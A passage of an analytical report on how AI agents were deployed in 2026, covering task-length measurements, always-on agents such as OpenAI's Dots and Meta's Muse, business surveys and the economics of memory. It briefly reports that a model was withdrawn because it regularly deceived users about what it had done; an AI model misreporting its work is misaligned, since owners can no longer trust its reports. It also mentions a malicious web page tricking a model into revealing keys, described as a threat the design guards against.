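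Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such data discredit forecasts based on METR's chart. Naam's figures imply that the 80% success horizon for real work is only about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and nine inside Google. Naam puts the horizons implied by the chart at 33 and 41 times those lengths, respectively. But Naam derived the longer horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, rather than from METR measurements, so part of the gap could come from the conversion.

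If agents succeeded at 46% of tasks around three hours long and 80% of 12-minute tasks, the curve would also be much flatter than in the example above, with a slope of about 0.4 instead of 0.7. Agents would fail at many short tasks and succeed at a fair number of long ones. That is plausible for real requests, which can be vague, depend on knowledge the agent lacks, or be impossible for anyone. Impossible requests lower the 80% horizon most, because no improvement in the model can raise the success rate on them.

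Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, found a similar gap when it tried six models on tasks its own staff needed done (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra...*). None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its capabilities index. Naam is therefore right that a week-long horizon on METR's tasks doesn't mean a company can hand over a week of ordinary work. Epoch's result is weaker evidence about the direction of progress, since agents can improve quickly and still fall short of an employee.

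### How long people let agents run

Anthropic's study of Claude Code measures how long agents run in practice. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, it asks a question or the user interrupts. The median turn stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

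Turn length then fell somewhat after mid-January. The user base had doubled by mid-February, and Anthropic suggests that the new users brought shorter tasks. It also suggests that people returned from holiday hobby projects to more limited work. The figures on turn length cover only interactive Claude Code sessions and leave out agents that wake themselves on a timer. Clicking to approve an action isn't one of the events that end a turn, so a 45-minute turn could include several approvals.

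At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, but users could turn on full automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%, though still less than half. Running without approvals in Claude Code was therefore optional on the adoption scale.

Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Users who approve every command have little need to interrupt because they can refuse the next one, but users who let Claude run have to watch for trouble and step in. Users most often interrupted to correct Claude or give it technical information it lacked, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

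On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped itself more often than users interrupted it. Overall, 35% of its stops were to offer a choice between approaches, 12% to ask for passwords or other access, and 11% to get approval. Users could prevent some of these stops by supplying passwords at the start, but a choice between two designs may depend on preferences they haven't yet formed.

Developers who build their own agents on Claude also supervise complex work less closely than simple work. Anthropic had Claude classify tool calls and found some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

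Later data show heavier use but don't measure how long agents work without a person. A second Anthropic study, of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Those hours could consist of one long run a day or hundreds of short exchanges.

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) estimates that in May 2026, 70.2% of sampled individual Codex users made at least one request that would take a person more than an hour, and 25.6% made at least one that would take more than eight hours. A language model estimated these times from the transcripts, and the figures include requests that Codex failed at.

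By June, the heaviest 1% of daily users among OpenAI's staff regularly ran more than 60 hours of Codex work in a day, so at least three agents must have been working at once for part of it. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. These totals don't show how long any agent worked without a person, because sixty one-hour runs would add as much as one 60-hour run.

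### Why agents run for less time than they could

Anthropic sees a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It contrasts METR's estimated time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 with a 99.9th percentile turn of about 42 minutes, but warns that the two are not directly comparable. METR's horizon is based on how long tasks take a person, which weakens the contrast further. If Claude works six times as fast as a person, it finishes a five-hour task in 50 minutes, so the longest turns would already be close to its horizon.

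The longest turns grew smoothly, without jumps when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that model ability was not the only limit. Users probably came to trust the product and gave it larger tasks, while Anthropic improved the harness. Inside Anthropic, success on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, even as the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

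Still, an overhang doesn't mean users are being too cautious. In METR's tests, nobody can help the agent, and a failed attempt wastes only computing time. A programmer who leaves an agent alone for an hour may come back to a wrong design and an hour's work to undo. Pausing after ten minutes so the programmer can choose between two designs takes little time and may save most of that hour.

The time needed to check the result also matters. If an agent succeeds at 80% of three-hour tasks, the user must still find the one in five that failed. Tests can catch many failures in code, which may be why software accounts for nearly half of the tool calls that Anthropic sampled from developers' agents. Checking a legal brief can take almost as much expertise as writing it, so a lawyer may gain little from an agent that works alone for longer.

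## What is an always-on agent, and who offers one?

An always-on agent keeps its state between tasks and starts work when an event, a timer or a message from its user triggers it. Meta and OpenAI launched personal assistants of this kind in September 2026, and several other companies now offer one. These products have memory and long-running autonomy built in, but most people still have to choose the product or pay for it.

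### From a price change to a message

Anthropic notes in its November 2026 guide that "always-on" describes what the user experiences. The software sleeps between runs, using no tokens, and each run uses the same loop as any other agent. An always-on agent adds five parts around that loop: an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox.

The three-week fare watch shows what each part does. Suppose the user wants to fly from Lisbon to Oslo for less than €200 and has told the assistant to ask before paying. On day nine the fare drops from €240 to €185, and a price-tracking service sends a webhook, an automatic message from one program to another.

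The webhook goes to the event inbox. A program called a handler writes it to a list in a database, and a second program, the worker, reads the list and starts the agent. Anthropic warns that having the tracking service start the agent directly, though simpler, can fail in two ways. If the airline sent a schedule change at the same moment, two runs would start at once and could conflict. If the server crashed as the fare alert arrived, the alert could disappear. An alert on the list is still there after a restart, marked as unfinished. The worker can also detect when the same webhook is sent twice, so the user doesn't get two messages or two tickets.

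A timer can start an agent when nothing sends it an alert. Without a price feed, for example, a timer could start the assistant at seven each morning to look up prices itself. Anthropic's hosted agent service added such schedules in a public beta on 9 June 2026, according to Tech Times' *Claude Managed Agents Add Cron Schedules and Credential Vaults* (2026). Anthropic says the agent starts a new session for each scheduled run.

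The system has to store the timer outside the running program. Cloudflare's developer guide, *Long-running Agents*, lists schedules and saved data among the things that survive when an agent hibernates or restarts. Ordinary timers and variables in memory don't. A fare watch that relied on them would end at the first restart, and the user might assume the price had never dropped.

Each run starts in a new session, so the model has no information about the Oslo task until the harness loads the stored notes. These contain the price limit, the user's dislike of overnight layovers and the results of earlier runs, such as a €195 flight that the user turned down because it left at five in the morning. Keeping one session open for three weeks would work less well, because a model's performance declines long before its context window is full, according to the essay *Long-running Agents* (not Cloudflare's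 guide of the same title).

The assistant finds that the €185 flight leaves at 10:40. Its permissions determine what it can do next, and in this case it may search but not pay. Permissions also control access to passwords. The June beta let developers keep API keys, the passwords that programs use, in a vault. The readable key never enters the model's context window, so a malicious web page could not trick the model into revealing it.

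Finally, the assistant writes a message offering to buy the ticket, and the outbox delivers it to the user's phone. The assistant records the offer in its memory and goes idle. When the user replies "yes" two hours later, the reply enters the inbox as a new event and starts a second run, which should check the fare again before paying.

The whole job spans three weeks but uses perhaps a few minutes of computing. Measuring the length of each run would show only short stretches of work, even though the assistant went days at a time without anyone directing it.

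### Which of the four properties it needs

An always-on agent needs both memory and long-running autonomy. The fare watch fails without stored state, and if the agent had no inbox or timers, it would be an ordinary chat assistant that remembers its user and waits for the next message.

An always-on agent doesn't have to edit itself. None of the five parts changes the agent's instructions or code, and the fare watch can follow the same booking procedure on the last day as on the first. OpenClaw, also an always-on agent, revises its own skill files by default, but it would still wake on a timer if a user required approval for those edits.

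An always-on agent doesn't need weight updates either. OpenAI's Dots learn their owners' preferences from feedback, which they could do, and probably do, by storing the preferences as text. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI began sending a Dot's tasks to different models, including GPT-6.1 Terra, instead of running them all on GPT-6 Astra. Preferences stored in Astra's weights would be missing whenever Terra did the work.

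Anthropic attributes the recent growth of always-on agents to models that are cheaper to run and have better judgment, including about when to check in with the user. Neither improvement requires a model that learns after release. Good judgment matters more for an always-on agent than for a chatbot, because an agent that starts work without being asked has more chances to bother its user about something trivial or to act on a misunderstanding.

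### How OpenAI introduced Dots

OpenAI had already released cloud-based "workspace agents" for teams. Ubergizmo (2026) reported in April that they can continue long tasks while their users are offline. Neowin's *OpenAI launches autonomous Workspace Agents in ChatGPT* adds that teams can run them on a schedule or have them answer requests in Slack. Workspace agents are shared within an organisation, whereas a Dot normally works for one person and looks for things to do without being asked.

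OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September 2026 for ChatGPT Pro and Business Premium subscribers aged 18 or older. According to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, each Dot has a cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. The owner can reach the same Dot through ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, Pro users in the United States have been able to text their Dots since 28 October, and a Dot can send the first message.

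OpenAI's own staff use Dots much like the fare alert. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, reports that when someone posts a bug report in the company's Slack, Dots start investigating right away. OpenAI also previewed "specialist" agents. An employer gives each one its own identity and passwords for a single job, such as processing invoices. Customers begin with small pilots, in which OpenAI's engineers help decide what each agent is responsible for.

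OpenAI tested Dots with some Plus subscribers in November, then extended them to the $20-a-month Plus plan worldwide on 2 December. In the same announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, it also added Business Standard accounts and opened the service in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, which the September launch for Pro subscribers had excluded. The Free and Go plans still have no Dots, according to Thesis9's *Does ChatGPT Plus Have a Dot Now?* (2026).

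Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company started with Pro subscribers because Dots need a lot of computing power and because a limited release would help it learn how people use them (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). At the launch, Altman told reporters to expect a product "for billions of people someday".

The rollout went furthest on ChatGPT Enterprise, the plan for large organisations. Access began as a beta that was off by default. From 18 November, Dots were available unless an administrator opted out, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. Each employee creates their own Dot, so "enabled by default", the phrase in OpenAI's December announcement, means that employees can have a Dot without asking an administrator, not that every employee has one running in the background.

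### What a Dot may do alone

When a Dot has no assigned task, it looks for ways to help, which OpenAI calls proactive research. Riley reports that the Dot has read-only access to its owner's apps during this time, so it can read an email but can't send one or change anything. When one early tester forgot to bill a publication, their Dot noticed, prepared the invoice and waited for approval before sending it.

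Two separate checks may apply before a Dot acts. Any action that could affect the owner's accounts or share information must first pass what OpenAI calls auto-review, which can happen without the owner seeing the action. The second check is the owner's approval, which Keverenge says a Dot seeks before sensitive actions. A monitoring system can also pause or stop the Dot. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) says owners can also set "Custom Rules" about what a Dot may do.

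| What the Dot does | What has to happen first |
|---|---|
| Looks for useful work in connected apps | The owner connects the apps; access is read-only |
| Changes something in an account or shares information | The action passes auto-review; the owner may also have to approve it |
| Requests a refund because a television is now $300 cheaper (OpenAI's example) | The owner approves |
| Buys something through ChatGPT Wallet, in the United States | The owner approves |
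| Works directly on the owner's laptop | The owner gives permission |

The second row can vary most from user to user. Forlini writes that a Dot can send emails for its owner, depending on the accounts it can reach. Whether it asks first presumably depends on the owner's rules and on what OpenAI counts as sensitive.

Dots mostly belong at L4 on the five-level scale of Feng and colleagues, where the user approves consequential actions. Looser rules could move routine tasks closer to L5. Proactive research combines high autonomy with low agency, because the Dot chooses the work itself but has few ways to affect anything.

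*OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that the journalist Casey Newton of Platformer tried a Dot before writing about the launch. The Dot turned down a radio show's request that clashed with Newton's schedule, answered a bookkeeper's questions and drafted an email to a lawyer. It also helped fill out an insurance broker's document by finding a lease, researching city websites and checking budget records. Newton preferred Dots to the other personal agents, but this was one person's limited testing.

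The insurance document also shows why an always-on agent needs to report its work accurately. Checking every answer against the lease and the budget would have taken Newton much of the time the Dot saved. The day before the launch, OpenAI announced it had scrapped a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had done. Dots launched on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI considers much better aligned. OpenAI still tells owners to review consequential work.

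Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, reports that each Dot will soon have its own email address and that OpenAI is working on having Dots help during live meetings. An email address would let people other than the owner send messages to a Dot, so its permissions would have to distinguish the owner's instructions from a stranger's.

### Muse and the other rivals

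Meta released Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026, three weeks before Dots. Like a Dot, Muse runs on a dedicated computer in the cloud. Meta lets people use most of it for free and sells subscriptions to heavier users. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has presented it as a future peer of Instagram and WhatsApp. An agent that is mostly free could spread faster than one that requires a subscription, though Meta's users still have to choose to use it.

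The start-up Instinct offers an agent for personal tasks that people use by messaging it. Newton described it in September as the agent that had recently captivated Silicon Valley, and Forlini names it and Muse as competitors to Dots.

There is less evidence on Google's Gemini Spark and SpaceXAI's Grok Bot. ClawBeat's *Nine agents now work while you sleep* (2026), a summary of an essay by Theodor Dimache, lists both among always-on agents that companies launched or significantly updated in 2026. It also mentions a "chief-of-staff" bot from SpaceXAI that delegates tasks to other bots. The summary appeared on 26 October, so Gemini Spark and Grok Bot existed by then, but it gives no launch dates or details of who could use them.

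ClawBeat's list of nine agents also includes Amazon Quick and Microsoft's Copilot Autopilot. According to ClawBeat, the agents typically have their own computing resources, work inside their users' accounts and start on a schedule or trigger, and some can spend money. They differ in how they handle risky actions and what records they keep for people to inspect, so users can have much more control over some always-on agents than others.

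Superhuman, formerly Grammarly, added a personal assistant to its Go product on 19 November. *Superhuman unveils personal AI assistant and expands Go across entire suite* (Dotson, 2026) describes an assistant that watches projects and to-do lists in the background, suggests next steps and drafts text in the user's style. It can also manage other agents, including specialised ones from outside companies. Superhuman says the assistant works with the user's approval, which suggests a narrower role than a Dot's.

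Anthropic has a similar product, Claude Duet, for professionals and small businesses. Duet completes tasks on request and keeps working in the background, but Dotson reports it is in private preview. Other developers can build an always-on agent on Anthropic's hosted service. Catherine Jue, a company founder who uses the service, describes having it check 30 days of usage data and flag sudden surges, so that staff can ask customers whether they intended the activity.

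### Has Codex's "persistent mode" shipped?

In August 2026, Wired reported on a "persistent mode" for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI's ChatGPT release notes, which also cover Codex, list no feature by that name between 21 September and 30 October. It may have launched outside those dates, but there is no good evidence that it did.

OpenAI has released related features under other names. Codex Cloud, which launched on the same day as Dots, gives each coding task its own online workspace, so the task can continue while the user's computer is asleep. ChatGPT also gained automations that start when something changes in a connected app, such as summarizing new information whenever it arrives in a channel. These features cover two parts of the always-on design, background work and events, but the user defines the task, while a Dot may find one for itself.

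### How far always-on agents have spread

| Product | Availability in late 2026 | Adoption level |
|---|---|---|
| Dots on ChatGPT Free and Go | Not offered | Absent |
| Dots on Plus, Pro and Business | Included in the subscription | Optional |
| Dots on Enterprise | Available unless an administrator opts out | Default access, but each employee creates a Dot |
| Muse | United States since 8 September; mostly free | Optional |
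| Gemini Spark and Grok Bot | On the market by 26 October | At least optional |
| Instinct | In use by September | Optional |
| Superhuman's Go assistant | Announced on 19 November | Optional |
| Claude Duet | Private preview | Optional for those admitted, absent for others |
| Codex "persistent mode" | No known release | Probably absent |

The table can't show whether long-running autonomy is standard, because it lists only always-on agents, which have it by definition. A better test is whether people who use a general assistant such as ChatGPT get an always-on agent without choosing one. Enterprise comes closest, but an employee still has to create the Dot.

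It is harder to establish how many people use these agents. Forlini calls Muse popular but gives no figure. OpenAI's announcement of the Plus rollout lists the plans that include Dots, which sets only an upper limit on how many people could have one. A count of Dots created would be more informative, but it could still overstate use. A Dot looks for work when it has no assigned task, so it could appear active in OpenAI's logs after its owner had lost interest, until the owner paused it.

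## How common are these properties outside the best-known products?

Most AI agents in ordinary business use are simpler than Dots or Claude Code. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) found that 68% of the deployed agents surveyed took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Most of the teams interviewed ran an unmodified model inside a fixed workflow. The 2025 AI Agent Index suggests much greater autonomy, mainly because it covers only agentic products.

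### Thirty agents in detail

Staufer and colleagues screened 95 candidates for the Index and included 30, with a cut-off date of 31 December 2025. They researched 45 fields for each product, including price, memory design and emergency stops, and found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. Twelve of the products are chat applications with tools, including Claude Code. Five are browser agents, which click and type on web pages, and 13 are enterprise platforms, on which businesses build agents for work such as sales and support.

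To qualify, a product had to operate at L2 or above on the five-level autonomy scale and pursue a broad goal by making at least three tool calls on its own. It also needed write access to a computer and the ability to handle varied tasks with vague instructions. Staufer and colleagues required it to be public, general-purpose and usable without programming skills. It also had to attract many searches or come from a large or prominent developer.

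Autonomy differed by type of product:

| Type of product | Autonomy level | How it typically works |
|---|---|---|
| Chat applications | L1–L3 | The agent carries out one set of actions, then waits for the next prompt |
| Browser agents | L4–L5 | The user assigns a task and has little chance to steer until it ends |
| Enterprise platforms, during design | L1–L2 | A person sets the triggers, actions and limits, often with AI help |
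| Enterprise platforms, once deployed | L3–L5 | An event such as a new email can start the agent |

Some products fall outside the range for their type. Staufer and colleagues put ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, at L2 to L4. Claude Code ranges from L1 to L4, depending on whether the user only asks for a plan or turns on automatic approval. The ratings are also partly guesswork because they weren't based on experimental tests. The AI Agent Index's *Comet* entry puts Perplexity's browser at L4 to L5 because the annotators had never seen it ask for approval and couldn't tell whether it ever would.

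The enterprise ratings describe what a customer can build, since Staufer and colleagues assessed the most capable agent that each platform made easy to set up. In HubSpot's marketing and sales software, for example, a business creates an agent by filling in a template, and the agent's actions require approval by default. But the business can have the agent start whenever a customer record changes and work in the background without approval, which Staufer and colleagues rate L5. They found that agents on six platforms, including Microsoft's Copilot Studio and the automation tool n8n, can run from trigger to result with no human involvement. The Index doesn't show how many customers run agents this way.

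### Why the Index can't be used to count memory or agentic AI

Each AI Agent Index entry has a field for memory, but the answers are too uneven to count. The ChatGPT Agent entry lists access to chat history and a store of memories, while the Claude Code entry describes a hierarchy of text files. The Comet entry says that it has memory but gives few details, and the Copilot Agents entry mentions only "a memory system". For another enterprise platform, the Index cites an article that "suggests you can make agents with memory".

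Staufer and colleagues give no total. A total would count that last platform, where customers may be able to add memory, the same as a product that remembers every user by default. The field also covers short-term memory, which any chat has while it lasts, so a completed entry doesn't necessarily mean anything carries over to the next session.

The Index also can't show what share of deployed AI is agentic, because its entry criteria exclude AI that isn't. Dividing its 30 entries by the 95 candidates doesn't give that share either. Staufer and colleagues found candidates partly by asking AI models for products that were "actually agentic, not just AI chatbots", and they excluded some for reasons unrelated to autonomy. For example, they excluded GitHub Copilot's agent because it was too specialised in coding. A program that only sorts a company's incoming email would not have been a candidate,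 however many companies used one.

The same problem affects the trend over time. Of the 30 products, 24 launched or gained major agentic features in 2024 or 2025. Companies were releasing more agents, but they may have released an even larger number of simple AI features in those years, which the Index would not include.

### What businesses had running in 2025

Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners about the agents they had built. Of those surveyed, 86 described systems in production or in a pilot, and these systems came from 26 fields, including banking, healthcare and retail. Every question was optional, so the figures on steps come from 60 answers. In 68% of those systems, the agent took ten steps or fewer before a person intervened, and in 47% it took fewer than five.

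Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. One system that helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The model has some freedom within each task but can't choose to skip the review or to phone the insurer. Agentic AI chooses its own series of actions, so this system is a borderline case, although its developers call it an agent. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated environment with strict automated checks.

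The interviews also suggest that continual learning through weights is rare. Fourteen of the 20 teams used their supplier's models unmodified. Five had fine-tuned a model on examples, at least for some customers, and one used a model trained with reinforcement learning. At most these six teams had models that learn continually, since a model that is trained once and then left unchanged does not.

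People also wrote most of the instructions. In the survey, 34% of systems had prompts written entirely by hand, and 45% had prompts that a person drafted with help from a language model. Only 9% used software that optimises prompts automatically. That figure is the survey's closest measure of self-editing, but it may overstate how many agents changed their own instructions in use, because developers can run such software before release.

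These percentages are rough. Even a random sample of 60 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, and Pan and colleagues instead recruited people through events and their own professional networks. They caution against treating the results as fixed estimates of prevalence. They also surveyed only people who build agents, so simple chatbots and classifiers are missing here too. That strengthens the conclusion that short runs are typical of deployed AI, because they were the norm even among systems whose makers consider them agents.

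The age of the data is a bigger problem. Teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, and the best models can now complete tasks many times longer than the best models could then. Businesses may now allow their agents more steps.

Short runs can be consistent with the Index's high autonomy ratings. Suppose a travel company's agent starts when a customer's email arrives, recognises a refund request, finds the booking and opens a support case. Nobody directs or approves these steps, so the agent could rate L5, even though it takes only three before an employee reads the case.

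### Where simple systems persist, and why

Fixed designs are common in customer support. *Agentic Support Services Benchmarking Enterprise Software Customer Help* (2025), from the analyst firm Futurum, describes the typical agent in subscription business software as a workflow built around a language model. The system searches for relevant documents, has the model write a reply and then calls another program, for example to create a ticket or pass the customer to a person. According to Futurum, these agents don't continuously update their weights or knowledge base.

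Nine of the 20 systems in Pan and colleagues' interviews were also built around searching company documents. Some had more than 20 subtasks with a specified search at each one, so even an elaborate system can leave the model few choices.

The teams said they limited their agents mainly to keep them reliable. If each step has a 98% chance of being right and errors are independent, an agent completes ten steps without a mistake 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰), but 50 steps only 36% of the time. A person who checks the work after ten steps can correct an error before the agent builds on it. Teams also cited delays and the difficulty of predicting an agent's plans.

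Mistakes can also go unnoticed for a long time. The insurance system's developers may learn of an error only when a patient's approval is late or someone loses money. Among the surveyed systems whose developers described their evaluation methods, 74% relied on people to check the output.

Model upgrades give teams another reason to keep their designs simple. Some teams found that a new model broke prompts and workflows they had built around the old one, and one kept older models running for this reason. Teams that fine-tune a model also have to pay for retraining when they switch.

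Fixed workflows can still run for a long time. Fifteen of the 20 systems could work in the background, and some processed requests in overnight batches. An overnight batch is weak evidence that businesses trust agents with long jobs if it consists of many short ones. For example, a batch of 2,000 insurance claims might take all night, with each claim going through the same three tasks.

The simplest systems make a single model call, for example to label an email as a refund request or a complaint. Neither the Index nor Pan and colleagues' survey can show how common these systems are. A program that labels emails one at a time doesn't need to remember last week's emails or plan a next step. Continual learning could help if customers began writing about a new kind of problem, but a developer could also just add a label.

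### Business use in 2026

More recent figures suggest that businesses that already use agents are using more of them. Salesforce, which sells the agent platform Agentforce, analysed customers' usage from February 2025 to April 2026. It found that organisations had nearly tripled the number of agents they had activated by the end of the fiscal year, and that weekly use by employees had also tripled. These figures measure actual use rather than plans, but they cover only businesses that used agents consistently, so they leave out companies that tried Agentforce briefly and gave up.

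Futurum's *Salesforce’s Agentic Enterprise Index* reports a survey of 833 business software decision-makers from the second half of 2026. The sample is broader, but the questions were about expectations. 43% of respondents expected generative AI to reach them mainly through autonomous agents, and 31% preferred assistants that respond to a user's prompts. Futurum interprets this as support for Salesforce's focus on agents over Microsoft's focus on assistants, but it could equally show that more than half of respondents don't expect autonomous agents to be the main form.

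Microsoft advises customers to start with the ordinary Microsoft 365 Copilot by default and to use a separate product, Cowork, for long-running tasks with many steps. Long-running autonomy is therefore optional for a business that follows this advice.

None of these figures gives the share of all businesses currently using an agent. Measuring this would require asking a random sample of firms a narrow question, such as whether an agent had finished a task for them in the past week without a person directing each step.

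### Adoption by type of product

The table below uses the four adoption levels to rate each type of product in late 2026. Only persistent memory in consumer assistants is clearly standard. Memory may also be standard in coding agents, but there is less evidence for products other than Claude Code. The enterprise column relies partly on data from 2025, so it may understate current adoption. "Continual learning" here means lasting changes to the model's weights.

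| Property | Consumer assistants | Coding agents | Enterprise platforms | Plain model interfaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent memory | Default in ChatGPT and Claude; at least optional in Gemini | Default in Claude Code | Mostly optional | Optional; the developer supplies the storage |
| Continual learning | Probably absent | Default in Cursor, through models all users share; little evidence elsewhere | Mostly absent | Absent; one-off tuning is optional on some platforms |
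| Self-editing | Default in the open-source agents OpenClaw and Hermes Agent; little evidence in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini | Optional | Mostly absent | Absent unless the developer builds it |
| Long-running autonomy | Optional, through products such as Dots and Muse | Optional | Optional; the customer sets triggers and approvals | Absent from a single call; optional through hosted agent services |

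## Why do companies add these properties, and what holds them back?

Companies that charge by use earn more from an agent that works through a long task than from a chatbot that answers one question, and Anthropic's revenue suggests how large this business has become. Companies may also hope memory will keep users from leaving, but payment data suggest it has had only a weak effect so far. The evidence for other reasons comes mostly from the companies' own statements. The main obstacle is the cost of computing, especially for always-on agents on flat monthly plans.

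### Less repetition

Memory saves users from explaining the same things in every chat. OpenAI gives the example of an underwater photographer shopping for flash equipment. With memory, ChatGPT names a trigger that suits the photographer's camera and housing instead of replying with a general checklist.

OpenAI supports its case with its own test scores, not with evidence that people who have memory stay longer or pay more. Because it introduced the new system in stages, it could have collected such evidence by comparing users who had the system with similar users who were still waiting.

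An always-on agent can help users without being asked. Ortiz, a reporter who had rarely found agents helpful, changed her mind after a Dot began sending her useful observations without instructions. Her experience is a good reason to try the product, but it doesn't show that people will keep paying for it.

### Does memory keep users from leaving?

*Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that people who change assistants lose a memory tailored to them and have to teach the new one their preferences. Leaving may also be emotionally hard if they have confided in the old assistant. The paper predicts that this will help leading companies keep their users, but less so if people can take their data with them. It doesn't measure this effect.

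Companies have an interest in making it easier for users to switch from a rival's chatbot. Anthropic's March 2026 import tool lets new users copy and paste their history from other chatbots. MediaPost's *Google Lets Users 'Import Memories' Into Gemini* (2026) reported a similar tool in September. Google's *ICYMI* (2026) explains that Gemini accepts either a ZIP file of old chats or a summary written by another AI. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) says that Meta also accepts chat files, while Claude takes a summary.

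A summary of the travel assistant's memory would probably include the user's preference for aisle seats and dislike of overnight layovers, but it might omit the hotel where the user slept badly last year. The chat file would include the hotel, but the new assistant would have to find it among years of conversations.

*Beyond Provenance* (2026), an economic model of personalised memory, concludes that no established company will voluntarily make memory portable. The import tools are consistent with this, because the company the user is moving to builds them. However, most major chatbots let users download their conversations, which makes leaving easier.

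Businesses face a more technical problem when they move an agent's memory to a different model. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) found that memory stored as a network of linked facts carried over well. Memory that relied on embeddings did worse, and after a change of embedding model, one search system missed 40% of what it should have found. Two embedding models can give the same text quite different numbers, so a business may have to reprocess all its stored memory to search it reliably.

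*Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026), which uses the card payments of 174 million American consumers, provides the best evidence on whether consumers keep paying for AI services. About 2.9% were paying for at least one major AI service in April 2026. According to 凤凰网's report on the study, *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费* (2026), about 45% of OpenAI's subscribers were still paying a year after their first payment, as were 33% of xAI's, 30% of Anthropic's and 25% of Google's, compared with nearly 70% for Netflix and Spotify.

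Switching also increased around major model releases. Egan and colleagues interpret these patterns as signs of low switching costs and find that consumers increasingly see the services as close substitutes.

Card payment data can't isolate the effect of memory, because it doesn't show who had memory switched on. Someone who cancels a ChatGPT subscription can also keep using the free version, which has memory too, so a lost payment doesn't always mean a lost user. Memory may persuade some people to stay, but it clearly doesn't keep most subscribers paying.

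Data from email receipts support the same conclusion. YipitData, a market research firm, followed 2,439 Americans who were paying for both ChatGPT and Claude at the end of 2025. Six months later, 24.7% were paying only for Claude and 5.0% only for ChatGPT, although ChatGPT had offered memory for longer. Among people who had been paying only for ChatGPT, 80.4% still were. That is much higher than the 45% in the card data, partly because it covers a period half as long. YipitData also started with everyone subscribed on a given day, including customers of several years, while the card figures start with each person's first payment.

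### Selling work instead of answers

An agent makes many model calls to complete one task, and each call uses tokens that a company can charge for. Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investment research profile, lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. Answering a chat question by reading 2,000 tokens and writing 500 would cost 1.8 cents. An agent task with 30 calls, each reading 20,000 tokens and writing 500, would cost $2.70, or 150 times as much. Discounts for rereading the same text would reduce the difference.

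Anthropic already earns most of its revenue by charging for use. Sacra, drawing on the company's stock market filing, reports that usage charges brought in $26.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or 79% of revenue, and subscriptions brought in the rest. Net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, even after subtracting those who left.

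These are the strongest figures behind any of the commercial reasons, but they don't separate agents from simpler uses. A company that pays Anthropic to label a million emails also counts towards the 79%. Customers also mostly pay for tokens rather than finished work, so the customer in the example still owes $2.70 if the agent gets the task wrong.

Price cuts give Anthropic another reason to want longer tasks. The company estimates that lower prices reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still grew by about 47% because customers used the models much more.

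### Data from users and pressure from rivals

Companies can also improve a product by learning from how people use it. Cursor's training on programmers' reactions is the best-measured case, although its published results cover the quality of edits, not revenue or retention. According to Forlini, OpenAI told reporters that Pro subscribers had helped it make Dots more reliable and capable, but it gave no figures.

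What an assistant knows about its users could also be valuable to advertisers. MediaPost predicts that Gemini's imported memories will have a substantial effect on advertising, and Sacra reports that OpenAI has tested adverts in ChatGPT's Free and Go plans. Neither provides evidence that memory has raised advertising revenue.

Companies also have to keep up with each other. Egan and colleagues found that paying for several AI services was common but became less so as each provider's capabilities expanded. People may drop a second subscription once their main assistant can do the same things, so a company that lacks a feature could lose subscribers. But the study doesn't show which features matter.

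Competition with Meta's always-on agent, Muse, explains why OpenAI widened access to its own agent, Dots, better than it explains why companies launched such agents. Muse attracted 10 million users in its first weeks, and OpenAI took about two months to bring Dots from its $100 plan to its $20 plan. Forlini (2026), in *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'*, writes that Muse's success convinced the industry that personal agents were the next step. But SpaceX launched Grok Bot in August, before Muse came out, and OpenAI launched Dots only three weeks after Muse, which is very little time to design such a product.

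Anthropic describes similar pressure in its own research. The company expects to lose to its rivals unless it "closes the loop" by using AI to improve AI, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That pressure affects the development of new models, not self-editing in deployed products.

### How much cheaper agents have become

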